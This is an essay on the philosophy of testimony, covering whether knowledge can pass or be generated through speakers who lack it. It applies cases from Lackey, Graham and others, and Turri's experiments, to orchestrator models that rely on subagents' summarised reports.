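# Transmission and generation of knowledge when subagents report to an orchestrating model

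## Orchestrators, subagents and the question of who must know

In many AI systems, one language model, the orchestrator, splits a large task into parts and assigns each part to another model, called a subagent. The orchestrator then writes the final answer from the subagents' reports, so most of its information comes from other models.

Philosophers use the term "testimony" for learning by being told. One of their central disputes about it is whether a hearer can come to know something from a speaker who does not know it. Some hold that telling can only transmit knowledge the speaker already has. Others hold that it can sometimes generate knowledge, so that the hearer learns from a report something the speaker did not know. The dispute matters for orchestrators because subagents often repeat claims they have not checked.

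### How a task goes out and a report comes back

Suppose a user asks whether a factory polluted a river. The orchestrator writes a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, for each subagent. Each subagent starts with a fresh context window, the text that a language model can take into account at one time. In software from the AI company Anthropic for building such systems, the orchestrator can pass information to a subagent only through the prompt. The subagent has its own standing instructions and tools, but it sees neither the earlier conversation nor anything the orchestrator has already found. It then works alone and may search the web, open dozens of files and drop several leads, but only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. The orchestrator reads that message alongside those from the other subagents and writes an answer, in which it may shorten each report a second time.

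Other designs work the same way. In *LCM* (2026), which describes a method for managing a model's context, the parent model receives a subagent's final answer but not its tool calls. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal assistants, the orchestrator receives the result without the reasoning behind it.

Subagents return summaries to keep the orchestrator's context short. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the contents of its context less accurately as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) grows. A subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. If it goes through 40,000 and returns 1,500, the orchestrator sees less than four percent of the text. OpenAI also advises developers to have subagents return summaries and to keep raw output, such as test logs,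 out of the main conversation.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends delegating side tasks when the main conversation will not need their search results and logs again. This is a sensible way to save space, but it rests on the assumption that nobody will want to check the evidence behind the report. The information about whether a subagent checked a date or copied it stays in the subagent's context. Two reports can have identical wording even if one is based on a factory's own records and the other on a rumour.

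Anthropic's software preserves the evidence by keeping subagents' transcripts, and a developer can resume a subagent with its full history. Some designs also give the orchestrator more than a summary. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the combined result includes references to evidence, and the orchestrator can order a verification step when a report contains a disputed claim. Usually, though, the orchestrator receives only the report.

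### Two dates and a conclusion

We will use one example throughout. Subagent A reports that a plant began discharging waste into a river on 3 March. It took the date from a press summary and did not check it. Subagent B reports that fish in the river began dying on 5 March. From the two reports, the orchestrator concludes that the discharge came first.

If both dates are right, the orchestrator's conclusion is true, and a user who acts on it will not be misled. It is still an open question whether the orchestrator knows the conclusion or reached it by luck. Subagent A is a relay, meaning that it passes on a claim without checking it or adding evidence. The conclusion only puts two events in order and leaves open whether the waste killed the fish.

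The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses "testimony" broadly, for any case in which one person tells another something, in or out of court. A belief is a state of taking something to be true. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so for now "the orchestrator believes the date" can mean that it treats the date as settled when it works out what to write next.

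Warrant is whatever must be added to a true belief to make it knowledge. A gambler who feels sure a horse will win, and is right, has a true belief without warrant. Philosophers disagree about what supplies warrant; good evidence and a reliable source are two candidates.

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the believer formed it. If the writer of the press summary had the dates of the discharge and a later inspection in a notebook, and nearly copied the wrong one, then Subagent A's date is correct but unsafe. Many philosophers think that a belief must be safe to count as knowledge, and much of the debate about testimony concerns whether the speaker's belief or the hearer's can be safe when the other is not.

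### Must the speaker know?

The strictest view, the speaker requirement, is that a hearer can know a claim from testimony only if the immediate speaker knows it. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) collects statements of this view. Angus Ross wrote in 1986 that your telling me something can give me knowledge only if you know it yourself. Michael Welbourne (1994) made the speaker's knowledge a necessary condition of successful transmission. Robert Audi put it most bluntly in 1997: "Testimony transmits knowledge but does not, as such, generate it." But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Audi allows that testimony can generate justification. A hearer might therefore be reasonable in believing what an ignorant speaker says and still not know it.

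The requirement is intuitively appealing. Graham and Bachman, who go on to catalogue the cases against it, compare the hearer to a drinker who has a bar tab and no money, and who needs a friend with cash to settle the bill. Carter and Nickel put the idea this way in *On Testimony and Transmission*: "I can't give you what I don't have." Greco, in *The Transmission of Knowledge*, borrows from economics the distinction between production and distribution. Perception and reasoning produce knowledge, while testimony, on the common view Greco sets out, only distributes it, so the knowledge must exist before testimony can pass it on. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga concluded that testimony is then "a second-class citizen of the epistemic republic", since a community could never add to its stock of knowledge by talking.

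A comparison with memory gives some support to the requirement that speakers know what they tell others. A person can remember only what they already knew, and testimony might pass knowledge between people as memory preserves it within one person. But philosophers dispute the comparison, and Jennifer Lackey, the best-known critic of the speaker requirement, argues that memory, like testimony, can generate knowledge.

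The money comparison is weaker than it looks. Telling is not literally a handover, because a speaker keeps the knowledge they share, while a friend who pays the tab has less money afterwards. And even with money, a courier who has none of their own can deliver an envelope of cash.

### Must somebody in the chain know?

A weaker view, the chain requirement, treats speakers as couriers. It requires that someone in the chain know the claim, though not necessarily the last speaker. The usual source for this requirement is Michael Dummett (1994), who wrote that the first speaker in the chain "must himself have known it", or nobody further along can know it.

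Under the stricter speaker requirement, the orchestrator knows the date from A's report only if A knows it. If A relied only on the press summary, A knows the date only if the summary's writer does, and so on back along the chain. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony states that this regress has to stop with a speaker who knows directly, for example by perception. The speaker requirement therefore demands knowledge at every link, while the chain requirement demands it only at the first. Several philosophers moved from the stricter view to the looser one because of a much-discussed case in which a teacher explains evolution accurately without believing in it.

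Carter and Nickel state Dummett's condition as a requirement that the first speaker know the claim in some way other than by testimony. Paul Faulkner's version requires only that some prior speaker knew it. The two versions differ if the press writer guessed at 3 March and a later link confirmed the date in the plant's own log. Read literally, Dummett's condition then fails and Faulkner's is met. It seems more natural to treat the link that opened the log as the start of a new chain, in which case the two versions agree.

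### Is it enough that the speaker knows?

Both requirements concern what is necessary. According to the sufficiency thesis, if the speaker knows something and tells the hearer, the hearer can know it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the thesis with three conditions: the speaker knows the claim, the hearer comes to believe it on the basis of the speaker's testimony, and the hearer has no undefeated defeater (a reason for doubt that no further reason has answered). Gareth Evans (1982) and C. A. J. Coady (1992) both defended a thesis of this kind. Coady added conditions about the speaker's sincerity and the audience's willingness to take the words as an honest expression of knowledge.

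This matters for the discharge example because the thesis does not require the hearer to check. If the press writer knew the date, say from an interview with the plant's manager, then a subagent that accepts the summary with no reason for doubt can come to know the date too, and so can the orchestrator after it. It is possible to know a date without having verified it, as most people know their own date of birth, but people who worry about unverified reports often confuse not verifying with not knowing.

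So the verdict on A's report depends on facts that the report leaves out:

- If the press writer knew the date and A accepted it as true, every link knows, and all three theses are content.
- If the press writer knew and A merely copied a string of characters, with no view about its truth, the speaker requirement rules out knowledge for the orchestrator. The chain requirement does not.
- If the press writer was guessing and nobody later checked, both requirements rule it out, however careful A and the orchestrator were with the text.

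The orchestrator would receive the same sentence in all three situations.

The sufficiency thesis also has problems. Fred Dretske (1982) imagined George, who can always recognise a Medoc and knows that it is a Bordeaux, but who wrongly thinks that Chianti is a Bordeaux too. George drinks a Medoc at a party and tells a friend that the wine was a Bordeaux. George knows this, but Dretske denied that the friend does, because George would have said the same after drinking Chianti. If Dretske is right, a hearer needs more than a speaker who knows. Perhaps it must also be true that the speaker would not easily have made the claim had it been false. Graham and Bachman point out that this further condition might then be enough by itself, in which case the hearer could know even if the speaker did not.

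How much the hearer has to contribute also varies. Greco contrasts a patient who hears from a doctor that the lab results are negative with a customer who hears from a used-car salesman that the car has never been in an accident. The patient may simply accept what the doctor says. The customer needs some evidence that the salesman is honest, even if the salesman knows the car's history and is telling the truth. An orchestrator could be in either position. Determining which would require a record of how often the subagent's reports turn out to be correct, and a subagent's final message does not ordinarily include one.

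### Two ways in which no link knew

Unlike the dates, the orchestrator's conclusion that the discharge came first was not reported by either subagent. The speaker requirement and the chain requirement apply to claims that a hearer accepts because someone made them, so taken strictly they do not cover a claim that the hearer worked out. It is therefore ambiguous to say that a chain of agents produced knowledge which no link in it had, because the last agent may have either accepted the claim from a report or inferred it.

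On one reading, no subagent knew the conclusion but each knew a premise. Suppose subagent A has read the plant's discharge log and subagent B has read the river authority's daily counts of dead fish. Each knows one date, and neither knows that the two dates are related. The order of events is then distributed knowledge, meaning that it follows from what the members of the group know taken together, although no member knows it. When the orchestrator compares the dates, it learns something that no one involved knew before. Even Audi could accept this, because testimony has transmitted only the premises and the orchestrator has reached the conclusion by ordinary reasoning, as a detective does with two witnesses. The orchestrator still has to combine the reports correctly, which includes checking that both concern the same river and the same year.

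The other reading is much harder to accept. Here no one in the chain knew even the premises. The press writer guessed at 3 March, A copied the guess, and B took 5 March from an anonymous post online. Both dates happen to be right, and the orchestrator subtracts correctly, but reasoning cannot supply the warrant that the premises lack. If the orchestrator knows anything, its warrant must come from something other than its sources' knowledge. It might have background information that supports the dates. Or the channel as a whole might be reliable in a way that no single link is, which is roughly what Lackey and Graham propose for human testimony.

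In its original form, the example falls between these readings, because A's date is questionable and B's may be perfectly good. One weak premise is enough to put the conclusion in question, but the conclusion may still be safe because it depends on the order of events, not the exact date. Suppose that press summaries of this kind are often a day out and hardly ever more. The belief that the discharge began on 3 March is then unsafe. The belief that it began before the fish started dying is safe as far as A's report goes, since a one-day error in either direction wouldn't change the order. If the fish had begun dying on 4 March, a one-day error could mean that the discharge did not come first.

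## Thought experiments in which the speaker does not know

The speaker requirement covers every case of learning from testimony, so a single clear exception would refute it. Since the late 1990s, philosophers have invented stories to serve as that exception. In these stories, a speaker tells a hearer something true that the speaker does not know, and the hearer still seems to learn it. The speaker may not believe the claim, or may believe it without warrant. Something other than the speaker's knowledge must then explain how the hearer knows, and this varies a good deal from story to story.

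### A teacher who does not believe the lesson

The best-known thought experiment comes from Lackey's *Testimonial Knowledge and Transmission* (1999). Mrs Smith, a devout creationist, teaches at a Catholic elementary school that requires its teachers to cover evolution and keep their own views about it to themselves. She writes accurate lecture notes from reliable sources on evolutionary theory and teaches from them, without believing what she teaches.

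Lackey retold the story in *Learning from Words* (2008), adding detail about the teacher's state of mind. Stella teaches fourth grade and has been a creationist since she was young. She readily admits that the scientific evidence against creationism is overwhelming and that her belief rests on faith. She also thinks that she should not impose her religion on her pupils, and that a teacher's duty is to present what the evidence best supports. So she consults reliable sources in the library, prepares her notes and tells the class that modern *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils do not know that she is a creationist, and they believe her.

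Stella has the evidence, understands it and reports it accurately. She lacks only belief, but most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. Her pupils form the missing belief when they accept what she says. In *on testimony*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Lackey compares the orthodox picture of testimony to a bucket brigade, in which nobody can pass on a bucket of water without first having one. Stella appears to pass on knowledge she does not have, which the orthodox picture rules out.

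In Lackey's second case, the speaker also asserts something he does not believe. Sebastian, a paediatrician, has studied childhood vaccines for years and recognises that all the evidence shows no link with autism. Then his small daughter is diagnosed with autism shortly after a vaccination, and in his grief he stops believing that there is no link. When a patient's parents ask about the rumours, he tells them there is no connection, because he still sees that the evidence supports this and thinks he owes them the best-supported answer.

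In both stories someone other than the speaker knows, since biologists know about evolution and other researchers know about vaccines. For this reason Graham (2006), in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?*, denies that the case of Stella, the schoolteacher, refutes the orthodox view, and relies instead on a variant called Fossil. Fossil and Carter and Nickel's Grant Scholars both bear on the chain requirement. The strict speaker requirement concerns only the person who does the telling, so Stella's case is enough to refute it if her pupils gain knowledge that she lacks.

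### Speakers who believe without warrant

In Lackey's Persistent Believer, the speaker believes what she says and is right, but has good reason to distrust herself. Millicent's eyesight is normal, but a neurosurgeon has falsely told her that implants are making it malfunction. She accepts this but goes on believing what she sees. On her way out of his office, she sees a badger in a field that nobody else sees. She later tells her friend Bradley about the badger without mentioning the implants. Bradley has found her trustworthy in the past and believes her.

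The surgeon's statement is a defeater for Millicent. It cancels the warrant her eyes would otherwise give her, so she does not know that there was a badger. But her eyes work perfectly, so her report is as accurate as anyone else's would be. Bradley benefits from her eyesight and does not share her reason for doubt, because he has never heard of the implants.

In the master's thesis *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, Yu (2026) reassesses these cases and finds Persistent Believer the clearest challenge to the speaker requirement. The case involves no deception, and only Millicent's position is defective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a way to resist the challenge: if the defeater is serious enough to make Millicent's belief improper, perhaps it also makes her telling and Bradley's reliance on her improper. One version treats the speaker as the hearer's agent,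 so that the hearer answers for the speaker's misconduct. But Bradley could not have found out about the misconduct, and it did not make the report less accurate. It is hard to see why it should deprive him of knowledge and not merely leave Millicent open to criticism.

A speaker can also have evidence that is too weak to exclude a real possibility of error. In Graham's example, Judy and Trudy are identical twins who work in the same library. Susan knows Judy but has never heard of Trudy, and would mistake her for Judy. Judy knocks over a statue in front of Susan. Trudy had just walked past the same spot and might easily have knocked it over instead, in which case Susan would still have blamed Judy. Bill, who can tell the twins apart, is in the next part of the library, looking at Trudy, when he hears the crash. He telephones Susan to ask what happened, and she says that Judy knocked over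 a statue.

Susan does not know that it was Judy, because she cannot rule out Trudy. Bill can rule out Trudy, even if he never considers the possibility, so Graham holds that Bill learns from Susan something she does not know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Bill's belief rests on what he saw as well as on testimony. That seems a fair description, though most adult hearers bring some background knowledge to what they hear. Bill accepts the same claim that Susan made, unlike the orchestrator with its two dates.

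In Sanford Goldberg's Milk case (2005), a third person supplies the safety that the speaker's belief lacks. Every morning at 7:30 Frank pours out any leftover milk and puts the empty, opaque carton back in the fridge. He works in the kitchen until noon, then throws the carton out. One morning at 7:40 his guest Mary, who doesn't know about this habit, sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. She is right only because Frank forgot to empty the carton that day. Her belief is unsafe because it would have been false on almost any other morning. But if the carton had been empty, Frank would have spoken up and stopped Sonny from believing her. Goldberg concludes that Sonny's belief is safe and that Sonny knows there is milk.

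The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that there may be no time at which Sonny knows and Mary does not. Frank needs a moment to speak. Until that moment has passed, Sonny's belief is no safer than Mary's, and once it has passed without a correction, Mary can rely on Frank's silence as much as Sonny can. The objection seems right about the story as Goldberg tells it, but it depends on Mary's staying in the kitchen. If she told Sonny about the milk and left before Frank could speak, a correction would have reached only Sonny, and only his belief would be safe.

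Charlie Pelling (2013) describes a case without a bystander. Farmer Fred worries constantly that Randy is trespassing. He hears a rustle in the bushes, which might easily be an animal, jumps to the conclusion that it is Randy and shouts at him to get off the land. Fred is right, and Randy learns from the shout that he is on Fred's land. Fred was guessing, but Randy could hardly have heard the shout and believed it unless he was on the land.

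### Two errors that cancel

In Lackey's Consistent Liar case, the speaker does not even have a true belief about what she reports. A head injury has left Bertha with a compulsion to lie about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon who cannot repair the damage secretly adds a second lesion, which makes her misidentify animals in a way that offsets her lies. When Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, but she lies and says that she saw a deer. Almost everything she says about animals is therefore true. She tells Henry that there is a deer nearby, and he believes her.

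Bertha neither believes what she says nor intends to be truthful, but her two faults match so precisely that her reports are as accurate as those of an honest person with good eyesight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that anyone could gain knowledge by relying on such a speaker, and the story is so odd that it is hard to reach a firm judgment about Henry. The case is weaker evidence against the speaker requirement than Millicent's badger, but it is more useful for testing theories because it almost completely separates the accuracy of a report from the speaker's state of mind.

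### A child who repeats what he is told

Carter and Nickel give a much more ordinary example. Rupert cannot connect his laptop to his home wifi and suspects the router. He has laryngitis, so he writes down questions for his eight-year-old son, Ian, to ask the internet provider by phone. Ian repeats the provider's instructions to his father without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the connection.

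Ian can hardly know what he does not understand, yet Rupert seems to learn from him what to do. The provider's expertise and Ian's accurate repetition make up for Ian's lack of understanding. Carter and Nickel do not rely on this example, however, because a defender of the speaker requirement can call it hearsay. They define hearsay as passing on someone else's words without judging their reliability, and Ian relays the words as an answering machine would. On this account, testimony comes from someone who understands a claim and knowingly offers it for others to accept. Stella meets that standard, since she explains the claim about human evolution to her class and endorses it as someone with expertise.

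The reply preserves the speaker requirement by not counting Ian as a speaker. Rupert then has testimony from the person at the call centre, who does know, and Ian only passes it on. This is plausible, but Rupert knows just as much about his router either way. A subagent that copies a date from a press summary seems more like Ian than Stella, although whether it testifies at all is a separate question.

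### Speakers who know and hearers who do not learn

Other thought experiments are meant to show that a speaker can know something and still fail to pass that knowledge on. In an early example from Dretske, a wine drinker's report about a Bordeaux is true, but his false belief about Chianti prevents his hearer from gaining knowledge from it. In Lackey's Almost a Liar, Jill sees an orca while out boating and tells Phil about it. She is very reliable about whales, and Phil has good reasons to trust her. But Jill wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have reported an orca even if she had seen none. Lackey concludes that Phil does not come to know, although Jill knows and is telling the truth.

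In A Lucky Choice, nothing is wrong with the speaker. Pierre, in Chicago for the first time, asks the nearest passer-by, Zoe, for directions to the Sears Tower. She tells him it is six blocks east. She knows this and would not have said it otherwise. But everyone else in that part of the city is incompetent or a liar, and Pierre picked Zoe by chance. Lackey concludes that Pierre does not know where the tower is, and Graham agrees.

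Readers may well be less sure about Pierre than about Phil, since it can seem strange that people Pierre never spoke to should deprive him of knowledge. Whether they do depends on how he came to ask Zoe. If he had been looking for a tour guide's badge and she had been wearing one, the liars around her would not have mattered. But he simply asked whoever was closest, which is a bad way to find the Sears Tower when there are liars around, even though it worked this time.

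### Reliable statements and the information they carry

If a speaker's knowledge is neither necessary nor enough, something else must explain why people learn from one another. Lackey argues that hearers learn from speakers' words rather than from their knowledge. What matters is that the statement is reliable, which roughly means that the speaker would not easily have made it had it been false. Stella does not believe her statement about *Homo erectus*, but it is reliable, whereas Jill's statement about the orca is unreliable even though she knows it to be true.

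On this theory, the speaker's statement must be reliable, and the hearer must also have good reasons to accept it. Lackey imagines a person who sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English, and who reads there that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the alien's planet. Even if the diary is accurate and its writer is reliable, the reader has no idea whether aliens keep diaries to record facts, to deceive or to tell stories, and so, in Lackey's view, is not justified in believing it. Good reasons are also insufficient without a reliable statement. Suppose a trustworthy friend wrongly recommends someone as an expert on birds, and that person then says something about albatrosses that is true but came from wishful thinking. The hearer has excellent reasons to believe it but is still not justified.

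Graham's theory in *Transferring Knowledge* (2000) begins from Dretske's idea that a signal carries the information that P if, in the circumstances, the signal would not be there unless P were true. Quail tracks in the snow carry the information that a quail has passed. But if pranksters have been planting fake tracks, even the real ones carry only the information that a quail or a prankster was there.

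For testimony, the signal that counts is a state of the hearer. Call it U, the hearer's state of understanding the speaker to have asserted that P. Graham proposes two principles:

- The hearer comes to know P by accepting it only if U carries the information that P.
- If U carries the information that P, and the hearer is justified in accepting P, then the hearer comes to know P.

The choice of U matters in a case like Pierre's. The army of a small country plans a coup and has used bribes or threats to get the country's newspaper reporters to write that the president has been assassinated, whatever happens. Only Andy will report the truth. The assassination succeeds, and Andy is the sole eyewitness. Jenny reads his article, but she could just as easily have picked up another paper. Andy would not have written the story if it were false, so his article carries the information that the president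 is dead, but Jenny's understanding of it does not, because a fake article would have put her in the same state.

Graham explains the difference with light bulbs. Bulb A switches on bulb B, which switches on bulb C, so if C is lit then A is lit. Bulb D comes on if either C or a separate bulb, E, is lit. Someone who can see only D cannot tell whether A is lit, even though C would show it. The assassination corresponds to A, Andy's article to C, the fake articles to E and Jenny's state of mind to D.

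Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, restates the view in terms of safety. A hearer who knows must hold a true belief on a safe basis. He uses an example of two friends to show where this differs from Lackey's theory. Alan lives in Malibu, and both his experience of colours and his colour words are inverted. The sky looks yellow to him, he believes that it is yellow, and he calls it "blue", which is his word for yellow. Eddie, on the telephone in Chicago, hears Alan call the skies "blue" and believes that they are blue. Eddie would not easily be wrong, so Graham says that he knows. Lackey would deny that this knowledge is testimonial, because Alan never asserted that the sky was blue.

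The following table compares four of the cases. The last column gives the verdicts that Lackey and Graham themselves reach.

| Case | Speaker knows | Statement is reliable | Hearer's basis is safe | Hearer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creationist teacher | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Almost a Liar | Yes | No | No | No |
| A Lucky Choice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alan and Eddie | No | No statement that the sky is blue | Yes | Yes |

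Only the column for the safe basis matches the last column in every row. This favours Graham's theory over Lackey's, though not for someone who thinks that Pierre does know the way to the tower and does not count Eddie's knowledge as testimonial. Graham also points out that Lackey adds conditions about the hearer's surroundings, which may commit her to something close to his view. The two agree on the main point, that a report can be a good source of knowledge even if the speaker does not know it to be true.

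### Relying on a speaker or reading a sign

Audi and Elizabeth Fricker, another defender of the speaker requirement, replied in 2006 that the hearers in these stories do not really depend on the speaker. People can learn from an utterance without taking the speaker's word for it. Suppose a doctor has noticed that a patient is cheerful only when the sun is out. He arrives in a good mood and remarks that it is sunny, and she believes it because of his mood. She is using him as a sign of the weather, as she might use an animal's behaviour, so it does not matter what he knows. Faulkner (2009), in a review of *Learning from Words*, makes the same point about Bertha. Henry could use her as an instrument for detecting deer, but that would be ordinary reasoning from evidence, and a central case of testimony has to involve people telling us what they believe.

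Graham answers by comparing two pupils who are psychologically identical. One has a teacher who believes in evolution and the other has a creationist, but both teachers give the same lesson, that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Everyone agrees that the first pupil learns by relying on the teacher. The difference in the teachers' beliefs makes no difference to what goes on in the pupils' minds. Unlike the doctor with her patient, neither pupil has studied how well the teacher's utterances match the facts. So if the first pupil relies on the speaker, the second does too.

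This is a convincing account of how the children form their beliefs, but it does not prove that the second child knows. If the child's teacher were wrong, the child would think in the same way and learn nothing. To show that the second child knows, Graham also needs the claim that the creationist's lesson is a safe basis for belief.

Audi disputes this claim. He argues that pupils who simply take the teacher's word are trusting someone who will "deceive them when job retention requires it". If they have no other grounds for their belief, it is unsafe and they do not know. If they also have reason to think that teachers at their school teach only what is true, they may know, but not by testimony alone.

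The first part of this dilemma fits Mrs Smith, who teaches evolution because the school requires it. It fits Stella less well, since her own sense of duty leads her to teach what the evidence supports. Carter and Nickel, following Graham, think that the second part proves too much. Almost every pupil assumes that teachers generally teach the truth, so hardly anything learned in a classroom would count as testimonial knowledge, even though one would expect to find standard examples of it there.

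### Knowledge from testimony by definition

Another reply accepts that Stella's pupils rely on her and gain knowledge, but denies that this knowledge is testimonial. On this view, "testimonial knowledge" means knowledge that a hearer gets from someone else's knowledge. No thought experiment could then refute the speaker requirement, because a hearer who learned from an ignorant speaker would by definition have some other kind of knowledge.

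Lackey questions the need for the extra category. She argues that if a single explanation covers both the pupils of a believing teacher and the pupils of a creationist, then, other things being equal, it is better to treat them as having the same kind of knowledge. Graham draws a comparison with perception, where philosophers group seeing a colour and hearing a sound together as perceptual knowledge even though they are different.

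The definition does not change the answer to the question that began the dispute, which was what people can learn from those who do not know. However philosophers find it useful to define the term, the pupils still know something about human evolution that their teacher does not.

### A false assumption about the speaker

Fricker and Faulkner have a more substantial argument. They say that taking someone's word for a claim includes believing that the person knows it. If the speaker does not know it, that belief is false. According to the "no false lemmas" theory of knowledge, nobody can know something on the basis of a falsehood, so the hearer does not know either. The argument fits an ordinary reaction. Children who discovered that their teacher did not believe the lesson would probably be startled, and might ask why they should believe it.

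Graham and Bachman answer that the "no false lemmas" theory has well-known problems and is no longer a leading account of knowledge. They also cite Ted Warfield (2005) and Peter Klein (2008), who argue that people sometimes gain knowledge from a falsehood. In the polluted river case, for example, a careful reporter might write 3 March for a discharge that began on 2 March. A reader would still be right to conclude that the discharge came before the fish deaths, and it seems harsh to deny that the reader knows this.

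That example works because a truth close to the falsehood would have supported the same conclusion. Stella's pupils are in a similar position, since "she knows this" is false, but "she has good evidence for this" is true and would have supported their conclusion just as well. But the nearest truth in Henry's case is that Bertha's two brain lesions cancel each other out, which would never occur to him. The answer is therefore a better defence of the pupils' knowledge than of Henry's.

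Hearers also probably assume less than the argument requires. Graham notes that Fricker has also described trust in a speaker as the belief that the speaker would not make the claim unless it were true. That belief is correct about Stella, Millicent, and even Bertha. If hearers assume no more than this, their knowledge does not rest on a falsehood in any of the three cases.

### Whether ordinary readers think the teacher knows

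Stella's case would also fail to refute the speaker requirement if she did know about evolution. Turri, in *Selfless Assertions* (2015), tested whether people read the story that way. He was arguing against a different thesis of Lackey's, that people may properly assert things they do not know, which she had also supported with the stories of Stella and Sebastian. In four online experiments, US residents read about one of the two characters and rated statements on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

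Turri kept close to Lackey's wording, but in the first three experiments he left out her statement that the speaker neither believes nor knows the claim. He wanted to find out how people would understand the story without it. Participants rated whether the speaker believes or knows the claim, usually with the qualifier "at least on some level", and then whether the speaker should make the claim. The table shows how many agreed at least somewhat.

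| Experiment | Participants | Story | Speaker believes or knows it | Speaker should say it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | Sebastian | 89% | 84% |
| 2 | 51 | Sebastian, without "at least on some level" | 73% | 67% |
| 3 | 150 | Stella | 81% | 87% |
| 4 | 50 | Sebastian, with his lack of belief stated | 80% believes, 74% knows | 76% |

In the third experiment, separate groups rated whether Stella believes, knows or recognises that modern humans evolved, and the figure of 81 percent combines their answers. The average ratings for belief (4.04) and knowledge (4.40) were both above the midpoint of 3.5, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Turri also asked how bad it would be not to tell schoolchildren that humans evolved, and 82 percent called it bad to some degree. The worse people thought it would be, the more strongly they agreed that Stella should say that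 humans evolved. Their moral views did not correlate significantly with whether they credited her with belief or knowledge, so moral approval does not seem to explain those answers.

Turri concludes that the natural reading of both stories is that the speaker knows. Gaszczyk (2019), in *A Critique of Turri's Experimental Research on Selfless Assertions*, objects that Turri removed the sentences that made the lack of belief clear, and that nobody can say what believing something "at least on some level" means. Agreement about Sebastian's state of mind did fall from 89 to 73 percent when Turri dropped that phrase. Gaszczyk wrongly says that Turri asked about knowledge only with the phrase included, and predicts on that basis that knowledge ratings would fall to little more than half without it. One group in the second experiment rated the plain statement that Sebastian knows, and their average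 of 4.28 was slightly higher than the 4.12 for belief. Gaszczyk also overlooks the group that rated whether Stella knows.

Gaszczyk raises another objection that is harder to answer. Participants read that Stella believes evolutionary theory is false, yet most agreed that she believes humans evolved. Turri never asked them whether she believes in creationism, so they may have thought she held both beliefs, or they may have overlooked part of the story. The fourth experiment raises the same doubt. Participants read that Sebastian "does not believe that there is no connection", yet 80 percent agreed that on some level he does. Turri takes this as a sign that the natural reading is robust. But before running the experiment, he had warned that such a sentence might confuse people or that they might ignore it, and the results don't rule out either.

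If most readers are right about Stella, she knows what she tells her pupils, and the most famous case against the speaker requirement fails. The cases of Millicent, Susan and Mary would be unaffected, because these speakers believe what they say and lack knowledge for other reasons. Turri did not test these three cases, and he did not ask whether Stella's pupils or the parents in Sebastian's surgery came to know what they were told.

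## Whether someone earlier in the chain must know

Stella's pupils learn about human evolution from her although she does not believe in it, but biologists already knew what she teaches. A philosopher can therefore drop the requirement that the speaker must know and keep the requirement that someone earlier in the chain must know, as Faulkner (2018) does in *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*. On this view, the children's knowledge comes from the biologists, even though Stella, who lacks that knowledge, is the source of their belief.

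Graham agrees that Stella's case does not refute the requirement that someone earlier in the chain know, though he thinks the requirement is false. On Lackey's view, the children know because Stella's words are reliable, and they inherit nothing from anyone further back. The case includes both knowledgeable biologists and reliable words, so it fits either explanation. Carter and Nickel observe that readers tend to choose between the explanations according to the general theory of testimony they already hold. A case that could decide between them would need reliable words and no earlier knower.

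### Removing the earlier knower

Graham's Fossil case is meant to be one where listeners gain knowledge that no one earlier in the chain had. Mr Jones, a devout creationist, teaches second grade at a school that requires him to cover evolution. He keeps his views to himself, prepares reliable notes and comes to understand the fossil record well. On a field trip he finds a fossil, works out that the creature is long extinct, and tells the children that millions of years ago it lived where they are standing. He does not believe this, partly because he does not think the earth is a million years old. But he can read fossils and takes his duty to teach evolution seriously, so he would not easily have said it if it were false. The children believe him. No biologist has heard of this fossil, so if the children know about the creature, they are the first to know.

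Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, makes the same point with a football match. John wants to know what is happening in the match, but he is too short to see over a high wall. René is tall enough to look over it, but he is convinced that an evil demon is feeding him the illusion of an external world. He describes every move accurately, although he doesn't believe that the match or John exists. Because René's eyesight is excellent, John learns in detail how the match is going.

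One of Lackey's own cases has this structure. Millicent saw a badger but didn't know it was there, because she wrongly thought her eyes were malfunctioning. Nobody else saw it, so nobody knew about it before she told Bradley. If Bradley then knows, the chain requirement is false. Her case is useful because she does believe there was a badger. Mr Jones and René count as ignorant only if they really lack the belief, and most of Turri's participants thought that Stella did believe her lesson on some level.

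Carter and Nickel have a different worry about Fossil, that Mr Jones is not a practising scientist and does not follow scientific methods. They first replace him with Bella, a creationist post-doc. Bella finds a hoard of remarkable fossils and writes a report concluding that, by scientific standards, they prove that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She shows it only to Stella, who tells her class. Neither woman believes the claim. This chain is longer and begins with a trained researcher, but it has the drawback that Bella's conclusion is already in the textbooks, whereas Mr Jones told his pupils something new.

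### Other sources, unsafe reports and experts in the background

That drawback leads to an objection that Carter and Nickel raise against their own case. Stella must have come across human evolution in books and lessons long before she saw Bella's report, so her statement to the class has knowledgeable sources behind it, even if Bella is not one. The objection seems right about Bella, but it does not affect Fossil or René.

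Audi's dilemma, that the pupils' belief is either unsafe or not purely testimonial, applies more widely, but the claim about safety needs qualification. A teacher who says whatever her school requires is about as reliable as the school's requirements. The pupils' belief is therefore unsafe if the school could easily have required a falsehood, but her obedience doesn't make it unsafe if the curriculum follows the science closely.

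The claim about background knowledge confuses having such knowledge with relying on it. In his 2016 paper, Graham counts a belief as testimonial when the hearer relies on the channel of communication, rather than on background knowledge about it, to link the belief to the truth. Most pupils think that teachers are generally truthful, but it does not follow that they rely on this when they believe what a teacher tells them.

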